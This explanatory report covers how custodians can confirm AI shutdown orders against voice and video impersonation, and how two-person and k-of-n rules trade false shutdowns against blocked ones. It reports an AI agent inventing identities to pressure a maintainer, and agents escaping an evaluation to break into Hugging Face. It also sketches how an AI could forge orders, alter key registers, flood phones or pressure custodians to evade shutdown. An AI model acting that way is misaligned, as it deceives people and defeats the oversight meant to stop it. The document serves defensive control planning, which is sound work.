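In July 2026 the FBI reported that fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of one of its senior leaders and posing as executives or officials in live calls with AI video, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Warns of Deepfake Videos Impersonating IC3 Leadership*. In October the FBI warned about imitations of election candidates. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors have charged three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate executives. None of them had been convicted when the report appeared.

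In these accounts, the impersonators were people using AI tools, not an AI acting alone. The closest case to an AI impersonating someone unprompted came in July 2026, when a Mythos 5 agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, though it did not pose as the maintainer's superior.

### The Arup fraud

The reports on Rubio and Wiles mention no financial loss, but a similar deception cost the British engineering firm Arup about HK$200 million. In mid-January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according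 to the South China Morning Post.

Fortune (2024) puts Arup's loss at $25.6 million and reports that the employee had put aside his initial suspicions. ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim* reports that Arup declined to confirm the figure. The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen.

He could have made that enquiry before the first transfer. The fraudsters controlled both the message and the video conference, so the conference could not confirm the message, though it may have seemed to. Seeing several familiar faces may also have made him think that several people agreed. An engineer who received a shutdown order and then an invitation to a call about it could make the same mistake of treating the call as confirmation. Secrecy also helped the fraudsters by giving the employee a reason not to ask anyone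 else. Emergency orders may involve classified information, so the plan should name someone the recipient may always ask.

### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and tested the clones on 604 listeners (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025). About half the listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, they said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. The other listeners judged whether single clips were real or cloned, and correctly labelled 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

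*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller difference. Listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human in one experiment, and 70% of clones and 72% of real voices in another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people classified voices better than chance, but a custodian needs much more than a slight advantage over guessing.

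People also mistake real voices for fakes, and this may be getting worse. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. The players correctly identified 71.2% of fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar test in 2021, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.) In an emergency, a genuine shutdown order could therefore fail because an engineer takes the official's voice for a clone.

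Suppose a custodian thinks a call is equally likely to be real or forged, and can judge voices as well as the players in Müller and Choong's game. If the voice sounds real, the chance that the call is genuine rises from 50% to about 69%. If any fake would come from a commercial voice service, the kind players found hardest to detect, the chance rises only to about 62%. Both figures are far too low to justify stopping a major service or leaving a dangerous one running.

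Knowing a superior's voice may not be enough for a custodian to detect a clone of it. Lavan and colleagues used only unfamiliar speakers, so their results can't settle the question. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. This is thin evidence because it comes from one professor's voice.

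Officials may also be easier to fool than the people who volunteer for listening games, because they tend to be older. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a large earlier study in which older people were easier to fool. Müller and Choong found no such trend, but they only compared ages up to 49.

Brief training doesn't seem to make people much better at recognising fake speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 people about 12 minutes of recordings labelled as human or AI, and the listeners barely improved. In Müller and Choong's game, where players learned the right answer after each clip, accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up.

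These experiments also don't reproduce an emergency. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 listeners a simple memory task while they judged voices, and the task did not generally make their judgments worse. But an engineer deciding whether to stop a company's main product has more to think about than a simple memory task. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used scripts modelled on scam calls, and their listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. However, they tested only 22 people and used stock AI voices instead of clones.

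Software did better in Müller and Choong's test, with 94.5% accuracy, but they warn that detectors often fail on unfamiliar voice generators. Barrington and colleagues say that most forensic tools don't work during a live call. Their results suggest that open-ended questions may help, because listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. But an AI that can clone a voice can probably also answer questions, so the plan shouldn't depend on how the caller sounds.

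### Confirming an order step by step

Out-of-band verification means confirming a message through a separate channel that its sender does not control. Suppose a duty manager at an AI company receives a telephone call at three in the morning from someone who claims to speak for the Secretary of Homeland Security and orders a shutdown. The federal bill does not specify how the manager should check this, so the company and the department would need to agree on a procedure beforehand. It could work like this:

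1. The duty manager writes down the order and the time, and ends the call.
2. The manager ignores every number, link and address that came with the order, including the number on the telephone's display.
3. The manager calls the Secretary's office on a number from the offline contact list.
4. The manager reads out a challenge from a printed card, and the official gives the matching response from an identical card. The official then answers the same kind of challenge in reverse, by asking the manager for a response.
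5. The official states which system to stop, which measure to use and when. The manager compares this with the original order and records the result.

In the last step, the official should describe the order without prompting. If the manager asked "Did you order a shutdown?", a tired official who had ordered a milder measure for another system might say yes. Having both people answer a challenge also protects the official, who would otherwise have to trust that the caller worked for the company.

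The FBI similarly advises the public to find a number independently and call the person back. In Help Net Security's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026), Max Gannon of the security company Cofense recommends never using information from a message to verify it. But custodians should not have to search for a number during an emergency. The fraudsters in the July warning built a copy of the FBI's complaint website, and someone who looks up a government office in a hurry could find a similar forgery.

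An engineer also has to confirm an order to stand down through a second channel. That may feel unnecessary, because people expect to check an order to act but tend to accept an order to stand down. The procedure therefore needs to state that nobody may abandon a shutdown because of an unconfirmed message. If a caller claiming to be an engineer asked for access, the help desk would call the real engineer on the listed number and refuse to send a new password to any number the caller supplied.

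Companies should also record failed checks. If the Secretary's office denies sending the order, someone has tried to forge one, and other companies may soon receive the same message.

### Choosing a method

The procedure above combines a call-back with code words. A company could also accept digitally signed orders or require confirmation in person.

| Method | What it proves | What it costs | How it can fail |
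|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | The person who answers a listed number confirms the order | A few minutes, and regular work on the list | Someone has taken over the number or the telephone |
| Single-use code words | The other person has the matching card | Printing cards and delivering them by hand | Someone has copied the card, or its holder has left it at home |
| Signature from a hardware key | A particular key signed this exact text | Devices, a register of keys and a way to cancel lost ones | Someone has stolen the device and its PIN, or altered the register |
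| Confirmation in person | A person whom the recipient knows gave the order | Travel, or staff stationed nearby | The right person is too far away, or the recipient has never met them |

The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret word. A fixed word gives custodians limited protection, because anyone who overhears it can reuse it. Printed cards can instead list many challenges and responses. Both people cross out each pair after using it, so an eavesdropper learns nothing useful for the next call. The cards must never appear in an email or a photograph. They are cheap enough to give to every custodian, and they work without computers.

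A digital signature gives much stronger protection against changes to an order. The official has a small device containing a private key, a secret number that never leaves it. The device combines this number with the text of the order to produce a signature. The company checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't produce signatures. If someone changes a single word of the order, the check fails. The order should also include a date and a serial number, because otherwise someone could send last month's genuine order again.

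An AI could still attack the signature check without breaking the cryptography. If it could edit the company's register of public keys, it could add its own key under the Secretary's name and sign orders as the Secretary. If it controlled the computer that checks signatures, it could mark any order as valid. The company should therefore check signatures on a separate machine that the AI has never managed, and compare the register with a printed copy.

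A valid signature proves only which key produced it. The official who holds the key might have signed under threat or believed a false briefing, or the device might have signed different text from what the screen showed. A call to the official can reveal some of these problems, because the manager can ask what the order is for, and the official can express doubt or use a duress signal.

Impersonation by a machine is hardest when people meet in person, and the recipient of an order can also notice fear or confusion. Meeting in person is also the slowest method unless the right people already work in the same building. Homeland Security could station a liaison officer at each large developer, and the duty managers would know the officer by sight. The officer would still need a reliable way to receive orders from Washington, but the department would control both ends of that link.

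A call-back with single-use code words is probably the best minimum for most orders, because it is cheap and any engineer can learn it. Signatures are worth adding to government orders, which may be long and whose exact scope matters. Confirmation in person suits irreversible measures.

### How the second channel fails

A second channel may depend on the same network as the first. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telephone companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics.

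If the Secretary's office texted an order to a company and the duty manager called back on a mobile phone, an intruder in the telephone network might be able to monitor both. The agencies did not report that Salt Typhoon had redirected calls or answered in anyone's place, so the intrusion is better evidence of eavesdropping than of forgery. Eavesdropping alone is still a threat, because an intruder can learn from call records whom an official contacts in an emergency, and can learn any code word that people reuse by listening to calls.

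In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which a phone company can't read. This encryption protects the content of a message but doesn't prove who sent it, and the Rubio impersonator used an encrypted app. Custodians who rely on such an app should meet beforehand to compare the security codes it shows for each contact. Encryption also can't protect a phone an intruder already controls. Krebs on Security reports that after the Wiles case, Senator Ron Wyden told the FBI it should do more to recommend the stronger protections already built into most phones. Axios notes that government phones usually have better ways to authenticate users than personal phones do, which is a reason to list official numbers first.

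Email, chat and desk phones often run on a company's own computer network, so an AI with administrator access could control all of them without breaking into a telephone network. If a manager received an order by chat and confirmed it by desk phone, the AI could have faked both the order and the confirmation. The company should keep at least one channel that shares no equipment with the others, such as a mobile phone that isn't managed by company software.

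An outdated contact list can also defeat the check. A duty manager who calls an old number and reaches a stranger may be tempted to call the number in the message instead. The plan should list a backup number for each custodian and specify whom to call if both fail. Someone should also call every number once a month, because a list can look complete even when many of its numbers no longer work.

Recipients may also skip the check because the caller tells them to hurry. Bhatti and colleagues cite research showing that people under time pressure often rely on rules of thumb instead of checking systematically, and that some comply with scam callers even while expressing suspicion. The public advice to treat urgency as a warning sign doesn't help a custodian, because a real shutdown order would also be urgent.

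A request to skip the check is a better warning sign, provided that genuine officials never ask to skip it. They would have to wait while even a junior manager carried it out. The law could help by stating that a company will not be fined for taking a few minutes to confirm an order. Drills can make the check a habit, but they will do little good if the manager expects to be punished for checking.

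### How long confirmation takes

Suppose an order passes from an official to a company's duty manager, from the manager to an engineer, and from the engineer to the staff of a data centre. Each of the three handovers takes 4 minutes, including confirmation, and has a 10% chance of a further 15-minute delay because someone doesn't answer or can't find a card. These figures are invented to illustrate how delays add up.

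One handover takes an average of 4 + (0.10 × 15) = 5.5 minutes, so three take an average of 16.5 minutes. No single order would take exactly that long. The table shows the possible times, first if the delays are independent and then if one fault, such as a telephone outage, causes them all.

| Delayed handovers | Total time | Chance if delays are independent | Chance if one fault delays all three |
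|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 minutes | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | 27 minutes | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | 42 minutes | 2.7% | 0% |
| Three | 57 minutes | 0.1% | 10% |

The average is the same in both cases, but the chance of waiting almost an hour rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, which a planner would miss by looking only at the average.

Whether these times are acceptable depends on the system. If it needed six hours to copy itself elsewhere, even 57 minutes would leave plenty of time. If it needed 20 minutes, more than a quarter of orders would arrive too late, even if the delays were independent and everyone did their job. An AI could also make delays more common, such as by flooding the custodians' telephones with calls. If the chance of a delay at each handover rose to 50%, the average time would more than double, to 34.5 minutes.

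### Acting before confirmation

Custodians can avoid much of this risk by taking reversible measures at once and confirming the order before doing anything irreversible. The engineer might slow the system down or cut its connections to the internet and the company's other computers, leaving the model's weights intact. If the order proves false, the engineer reconnects the system.

In the example above, suppose each person forwards the order immediately and then confirms it. If forwarding takes one minute per handover, the data centre can isolate the system after 3 minutes instead of an average of 16.5. A forged order would interrupt service for an average of 13.5 minutes before the checks exposed it, which a company could usually tolerate.

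The rule should favour caution about the AI. An order to isolate a system should take effect even if it is unconfirmed, but a suspension should end only once someone has confirmed the order to stand down. A forged order to stand down would then have to pass the full check to have any effect. Requests for access must always wait for confirmation, because changing a password later can't undo what an intruder has already copied or altered.

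The plan has to specify in advance which measures count as reversible. Isolating a chatbot for 15 minutes is easy to undo, but if a hospital uses the same model to monitor patients, the interruption might do them irreversible harm. Such services need a backup before a company can apply the rule to them. Engineers also have to make sure that isolating the system won't disconnect the telephones they need to confirm the order.

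A harder objection is that a mild measure could warn a misaligned AI that a shutdown is coming. If engineers only slow the system down, it may use the remaining time to hide evidence or contact a custodian. When they suspect that a system is resisting control, it is therefore better to isolate it immediately. But incomplete isolation could also warn the system, and that could do more harm than a few minutes' delay.

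### When someone exploits the rule

A rule that lets people act on unconfirmed orders also gives an AI an easy way to cause short outages. One forged order a day, each causing a 13.5-minute outage, would take a company's service down for about 82 hours a year. As with badly set triggers, the greater danger is that staff would stop taking the alarms seriously. The forger could also learn how the company responds and how long it takes.

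A quick check can stop most of these forgeries. The company could require a single-use code word before it takes even a reversible measure, and leave the call-back and the comparison of details until afterwards. Reading out the code word takes seconds, and an impostor with only a cloned voice would not know it. A real official who has lost the card could not give it either, so the engineer should remain free to isolate the system on other evidence, such as a trigger agreed in advance.

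An AI might also forge an order to isolate the system that monitors it. Thirteen minutes without monitoring could matter far more than thirteen minutes without a chatbot. The plan should therefore require engineers who isolate a monitor to also suspend whatever it was monitoring, unless a backup monitor is already running. A forged order would then no longer let an AI act unobserved, though it could still disrupt the company.

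After a forged order, it is sensible for the company to stop accepting orders through the channel that carried it. But if the company does this every time, an AI could forge orders on one channel after another until no genuine order can get through. At least one channel should therefore stay open whatever happens, and it should be hard to abuse, such as a signed order that a known liaison officer delivers by hand.

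## Two-person rules: how many must agree to stop, and how many to restart

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. If an impostor fools one engineer into trying to shut down a system, the other can still refuse. The general form is a k-of-n rule, under which any k of n authorised people must agree. For example, a company might allow any two of five authorised engineers to shut down its main model.

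Requiring a second person to agree to a shutdown makes false shutdowns harder to cause but needed ones easier to block, since the AI can block one by misleading or blackmailing either person. If a rule requires k of n people to agree, a company can calculate how this tradeoff changes with k and n before choosing the rule.

### Always and never

The best-known two-person rules come from the handling of nuclear weapons. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. Military planners call the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma. As the defence publication War on the Rocks explains, states commonly manage it by requiring two or more people to agree at various points in the chain of command, though their practices may differ greatly.

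Commanders have worried that such safeguards would stop weapons from working when needed. When engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, began developing coded locks for nuclear weapons under President Kennedy, they called them Prescribed Action Links. The name later became Permissive Action Links, which its supporters hoped would placate the military because it sounded less restrictive.

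*The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, describes how crews launch the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile kept in underground silos. Each crew has two members, who must turn a key and three switches simultaneously to send one launch vote. A launch needs votes from two separate crews, so a single rogue or deceived crew can't launch a missile, which serves the "never" requirement. A crew can also try to inhibit an authorised launch, but to serve the "always" requirement, several other crews can override it.

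These rules apply to the people who carry out a launch. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, only the President could authorise one. The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves the final decision to one person, the Secretary of Homeland Security. Even a strict two-person rule for the company's engineers would not correct a Secretary who believed a false briefing.

### Calculating the two risks

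Suppose a shutdown is needed and each of n custodians has a probability q of being unable or unwilling to act, perhaps because of a persuasive message, a threat or a dead telephone. Suppose also that the custodians are independent, so one custodian's failure to act does not change the chance that another will fail. If k custodians must agree, the shutdown fails when at least n − k + 1 of them are unable or unwilling to act, because fewer than k remain.

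The chance of losing exactly j custodians is C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Adding the chances for every j that is large enough gives the chance of a blocked shutdown:

P(blocked) = the sum, over j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j)

For a false shutdown, suppose that no shutdown is needed and that an AI has a probability p of tricking or pressuring each custodian into acting. It then needs at least k of them:

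P(false) = the sum, over j from k to n, of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j)

Under a two-of-three rule with q = 0.2, a shutdown is blocked if two or three custodians are missing. The chance that a particular pair is missing and the third custodian is present is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two are missing is 0.096. The chance that all three are missing is 0.008, which brings the total chance of a blocked shutdown to 0.104.

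The table uses q = 0.2 and p = 0.05. Both numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how often an AI could stop or trick a custodian.

| Who must agree | Chance that a needed shutdown is blocked | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with no alternative | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Two of two | 0.36 | 0.0025 |
| One of three | 0.008 | 0.143 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.007 |
| Two of five | 0.007 | 0.023 |

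Replacing one custodian with two who must agree makes a false shutdown 20 times less likely, but raises the chance of a blocked shutdown from 20% to 36%. Letting any one of three custodians act makes false shutdowns more likely and blocked ones less likely. A two-of-five rule does better than a single custodian on both counts, because it requires a second person to agree but doesn't depend on any particular person. It still allows more false shutdowns than a two-of-three rule, since an AI has more people to target.

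The two columns describe different occasions, so a company can't just add them together. It has to consider how often each occasion arises and how much harm each error does. Suppose there are 20 opportunities for a false shutdown for every real emergency. Moving from a two-of-two rule to a two-of-five rule would then cause about 0.40 more false shutdowns per real emergency and prevent about 0.35 blocked shutdowns. The change is worthwhile if a blocked shutdown does at least 1.14 times as much harm as a false one. That condition is easy to meet when the system is dangerous and the shutdown is reversible.

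The results also depend heavily on q. If a more capable AI raised q from 20% to 50%, the chance of a blocked shutdown would rise from 0.7% to about 19% under two of five, and would reach 75% under two of two. Better selection and training of custodians can reduce both p and q under any rule. Wiese describes an Air Force programme meant to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

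Adding engineers does little to make a shutdown more reliable if one official must still order it. Suppose the Secretary has a 20% chance of failing to give a needed order, any two of five engineers can carry it out, and the chance that fewer than two can act is 0.7%. The shutdown then fails 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.007) = 20.6% of the time, almost entirely because of the Secretary. Reducing that figure would require giving the engineers authority to suspend the system without the Secretary's order, at least under triggers agreed in advance.

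### One event that stops everyone

The formulas assume that custodians fail independently, but a telephone outage might cut off all five at once. Adding more custodians gives no protection against a common-cause failure like this.

Suppose a common-cause failure prevents all the custodians from acting 5% of the time, and their failures are otherwise independent. Under a two-of-five rule, the chance of a blocked shutdown is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0067) = 0.056, about eight times the figure in the table. Increasing the number of custodians from five to ten would lower it only to about 0.050. Without the common cause, a two-of-ten rule would fail about four times in a million.

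A shared deception has a similar effect on false shutdowns. If one false report misled everyone 2% of the time, the chance of a false shutdown under a two-of-two rule would rise from 0.25% to about 2.2%. Requiring more signatures would not bring it below 2%, because the same report would mislead every signer.

The internet's domain name system provides a well-documented example of a k-of-n rule running into common-cause failures. The system turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers. These signatures ultimately depend on one master key, the root key, which people meet to use four times a year at key signing ceremonies in a secure facility.

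IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, to activate the device that holds the key. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven other volunteers. A key ceremony needs at least seven trusted people in four roles, including the staff who open the room and the safes, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020).

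That document puts the chance of finding a colluding group in any of the required combinations at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. For the three-of-seven rule alone, the formula gives a chance of about 0.4%, or roughly one in 270, that at least three officers are dishonest. The estimate falls below one in a million only after multiplying by the chances that the necessary administrator, witness and safe controllers are dishonest too. The whole calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', so a bribe or threat that reached several roles together could make the real risk much higher.

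The system can also fail to work when needed. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, a safe would not open although the combination was correct, and having more crypto officers there would not have helped. Drilling it open took about 20 hours over two days, according to Davies in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*.

Then the pandemic stopped international travel. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the organisation, which is responsible for the ceremonies, had spread the volunteers around the world to reduce risk in normal times, which now made them hard to assemble. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, reports the ICANN board's warning that failing to gather enough people could bring a "high risk of widespread outages".

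The organisers could assemble a worldwide group as planned, use only volunteers based in the United States on another date, or hold a ceremony with staff alone, according to a message quoted in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Kisteleki, 2020). For the April ceremony, four volunteers passed their credentials to staff and took part remotely. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to travel again that year. Olaf Kolkman, one of the crypto officers, told TechTarget that signing further ahead lengthened the period in which a stolen key could do damage.

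The solution kept the internet working, but it also gave one organisation's staff credentials that outsiders normally control. The rule still required the same number of credentials, but the people holding them were no longer independent of the operator. An emergency plan for AI could lose its independence in the same way if it let the company collect everyone's credentials during any disruption. An AI able to cause a disruption could then choose when the company collected them.

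ICANN also had time. Under IANA's procedures, operators who discover at a ceremony that the key is lost still have at least 33 days of signatures in reserve. Custodians who can't assemble while a dangerous AI is running have no such reserve. A ceremony that takes weeks to arrange is therefore a poor model for stopping an AI, though it may be a good one for restarting it.

### Fewer to stop, more to restart

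Factories have long used different rules for stopping and starting. Anyone near a dangerous machine can press its emergency stop button. Under the international standard for these buttons, ISO 13850, resetting the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to start it separately.

When several people repair a machine together, American workplace safety rules require each of them to attach a personal lock to its power supply. Any one worker can keep the machine off, and nobody can turn it back on until every worker has removed their own lock. Workers accept the inconvenience because a wrongful restart could kill someone, whereas a late one delays production by a few hours.

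The same reasoning applies to an AI system suspended on suspicion. As long as it stays off and no copy is running elsewhere, waiting does little harm except to its users. The formulas also work for restarts. In the next table, which also uses invented inputs, p = 0.05 is the chance that an AI, a manager or anyone else wrongly persuades a custodian to restart a dangerous system, and q = 0.2 is the chance that a custodian can't or won't approve a justified restart.

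| How many of five must approve a restart | Chance that a dangerous system restarts | Chance that a justified restart is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Three | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| Four | 0.003% | 26% |
| Five | Less than 0.0001% | 67% |

If any two of five custodians can shut the system down, requiring four to restart it is a sensible choice, because any two who still think it dangerous can then keep it off. If restarting took only three, two custodians could stop the system and the other three could immediately restart it. In general, if any k of n custodians can stop a system, requiring n − k + 1 to restart it ensures that no group of k can be outvoted while all its members still object.

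The 26% figure overstates the problem, because many of the missing custodians would be asleep or travelling, and a restart can usually wait for them. If each custodian's chance of being missing fell to 5% by the next day, a four-of-five rule would block a justified restart only 2.3% of the time. Waiting helps less if custodians are missing because of a continuing threat.

Any one of the five custodians should be able to isolate the system for a short time before a full shutdown. By the formula, this gives a 23% chance of a false isolation on each occasion. That would be unacceptable for a full shutdown but may be tolerable for isolation, which is brief and reversible. The plan would then require one person to isolate the system, two to shut it down and four to turn it back on.

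A single obstructive or deceived custodian couldn't keep the system off indefinitely, because the other four could restore it. Minuteman crews can similarly override a crew that tries to inhibit a launch. But the Air Force also worries about a missile failing to launch, so it has reason to want a quick override. Custodians of a suspect AI should establish why their colleague isolated it before outvoting them.

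A high threshold for restarting, meant to prevent careless restarts, could also discourage custodians from stopping the system at all. A custodian who expects a suspension to last for days will hesitate longer before ordering one. If this hesitation raised q from 20% to 40%, the chance of a blocked shutdown under a two-of-five rule would rise from 0.7% to 8.7%. The company could reduce the hesitation by promising to assemble the restart group within a few hours of any suspension.

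### Whether two people make two judgements

Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018 is a good test of what a second person can add. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January, a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency began an unannounced drill by phoning the officers on duty and posing as US Pacific Command. The supervisor played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "This is not a drill."

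Three officers received the call. One of them, who reported hearing only that it was not a drill, sent a real alert to the state's phones, televisions and radios at 8:07. The officer had to click "yes" on a confirmation prompt, but no colleague or supervisor had to approve the message. The FCC concluded in its final report that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

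The other officers who heard the recording said they had known it was an exercise, so a two-person rule would probably have prevented the alert. The agency afterwards began requiring two officers to validate every test and real alert. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee previewed a wider FCC recommendation that more than one qualified person should validate any alert affecting a large share of the population.

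A second officer would have helped because the colleagues had understood the recording differently. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", all three might have believed it, in which case a second signature would have added no protection. The software's confirmation question was an even weaker safeguard, because it went to the person who had already made the mistake.

The correction also took far longer than it should have. The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, but the agency did not send a correction through the alert systems until 8:45, which was 38 minutes after the original alert. It had no procedure for correcting a false alert. Staff tried twice to reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to discuss which kind of message to use, and once they got through, everyone on the call agreed in 45 seconds.

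Getting several people to agree was therefore a small part of the delay. This suggests that an AI company could require four people to approve a restart without making restarts very slow, if it prepared the procedure and contact details in advance. A long false shutdown would also do harm. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that Hawaii's false alarm had damaged the credibility of alerts, which could be dangerous in a real emergency.

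Research on two-person checks outside emergencies gives less reason for confidence. Banks and public bodies often guard against corruption by requiring two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. The economist Jan Schikora tested this rule in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), using a game in which officials could accept bribes. Pairs who decided jointly behaved more corruptly than officials who decided alone.

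Two people can discuss a bribe, and the more willing one can give the other reasons to accept it. Each may also feel less responsible because they have a partner. The experiment shows that adding a second person need not reduce corruption, although the formula for false shutdowns assumes that it does. The experiment used modest rewards in a laboratory, so it doesn't show that two custodians would be easier to corrupt than one.

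Hospitals use a similar safeguard when two nurses check a medicine before giving it to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double-checking produced fewer errors than a check by one person. Most of the studies comparing the two did not establish whether the nurses had checked independently, so it is unclear from the review whether independent checks fail or busy staff seldom carry them out.

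If each person makes a mistake 5% of the time (p = 0.05) and their mistakes are completely independent, both members of a pair make the same mistake 0.25% of the time. If the second person accepts half of the first person's mistakes, the rate rises to 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%, ten times higher. If the second person always signs after the first, the rule provides no protection against error, but the company still needs both people to be available.

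Two-person rules can also weaken when the danger seems remote. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* relays an Associated Press report about two Minuteman crews. Safety rules let one crew member nap on duty, but both must be awake if the blast door protecting the launch centre is open. Each crew left the door open while one member slept, and so relied on one person when the rules required two. The Air Force later punished the crew members.

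Each custodian should examine the evidence and write down a decision before learning what the other thinks, so that their judgements stay independent. The more junior person should give an opinion first, because it is hard to contradict a superior who has already spoken. If the two disagree, isolating the system gives them time to find out why.

### Making custodians more independent

Custodians with different employers are harder to influence through one manager or one company's computer network. IANA's policy requires the outside volunteers to come from separate organisations unaffiliated with those that run the root key system. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists seven crypto officers from seven different countries for each of the two sites. The list is public, so the system can't rely on keeping the officers' identities secret.

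An AI company could similarly include staff of the data centre's owner, a government liaison officer and an independent auditor among the people who must agree to stop or restart its system. These outsiders would need enough technical knowledge to judge the evidence, and a contract or law giving them authority to act. A competitor's employee would be independent of the company but might benefit from an unjustified shutdown. People outside the company take longer to reach, so most of those who can stop the system should work near its controls. The restart group can include more outsiders because restarting is less urgent.

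The company should also keep some roles separate. IANA doesn't let anyone who shares control of the root key share control of a related signing key, and auditors can't share control of either. Similarly, the person who maintains the AI monitoring system shouldn't also approve a restart based on its readings. If that person made a mistake or gave in to a threat, both the evidence and the vote would be unreliable.

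Custodians who must agree also need separate sources of information, so that one false source can't mislead them all. One custodian might examine network traffic that the data centre's owner records, while another examines the company's logs. However, a faulty source will sometimes make them disagree, which could delay a full shutdown.

Separate communication channels reduce the risk that one outage will cut off every custodian. Suppose five custodians use the same telephone network, which fails 5% of the time. Under a two-of-five rule with q = 0.2, the chance of a blocked shutdown is 5.6%, as in the earlier example. If three custodians use that network and the other two use a second network that fails independently at the same rate, the chance falls to about 3.1%.

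Splitting the group between two networks doesn't remove the risk, partly because losing the larger one leaves only two people, who must then both act. The split also fails if both networks depend on the same equipment, such as a single cable into the building.

Custodians in different places are less likely to be hit by the same fire, storm or power cut, and those in different time zones are less likely to be asleep at the same time. However, the pandemic showed that a widely scattered group may be unable to meet. Davies adds that building more sites for the root key ceremonies would ease travel problems but give attackers more targets. Each site would also stand unused for longer, leaving more time for someone to tamper with it secretly or for its equipment to deteriorate. AI custodians should therefore be able to order a stop without travelling to a shared room.

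Planners can look for remaining connections by taking each pair of custodians and asking what single event could stop or mislead both. The two may share a manager, receive the same software update on their phones or plan to attend the same conference. The company couldn't remove every connection, but it could at least make sure that any likely event would leave enough custodians able to order a shutdown.

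It also has to confirm that the custodians on the list can still act. IANA's policy requires the holders of the recovery shares to prove every year that they still have them. An AI company should check more often, since its staff change jobs and lose credentials. If two of five custodians have left and not been replaced, a two-of-five rule has become a two-of-three rule. With the invented inputs used above, that raises the chance of a blocked shutdown from 0.7% to 10.4%.

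## When a custodian fails: stand-ins, automatic shutdown and drills

Two-person rules and second channels help only if somebody has noticed a problem and a custodian is available to act. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent three days breaking into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took another week to work out that the agents were its own.

### How long the agents ran

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the following dates.

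| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software service. OpenAI takes the service offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
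| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37. |
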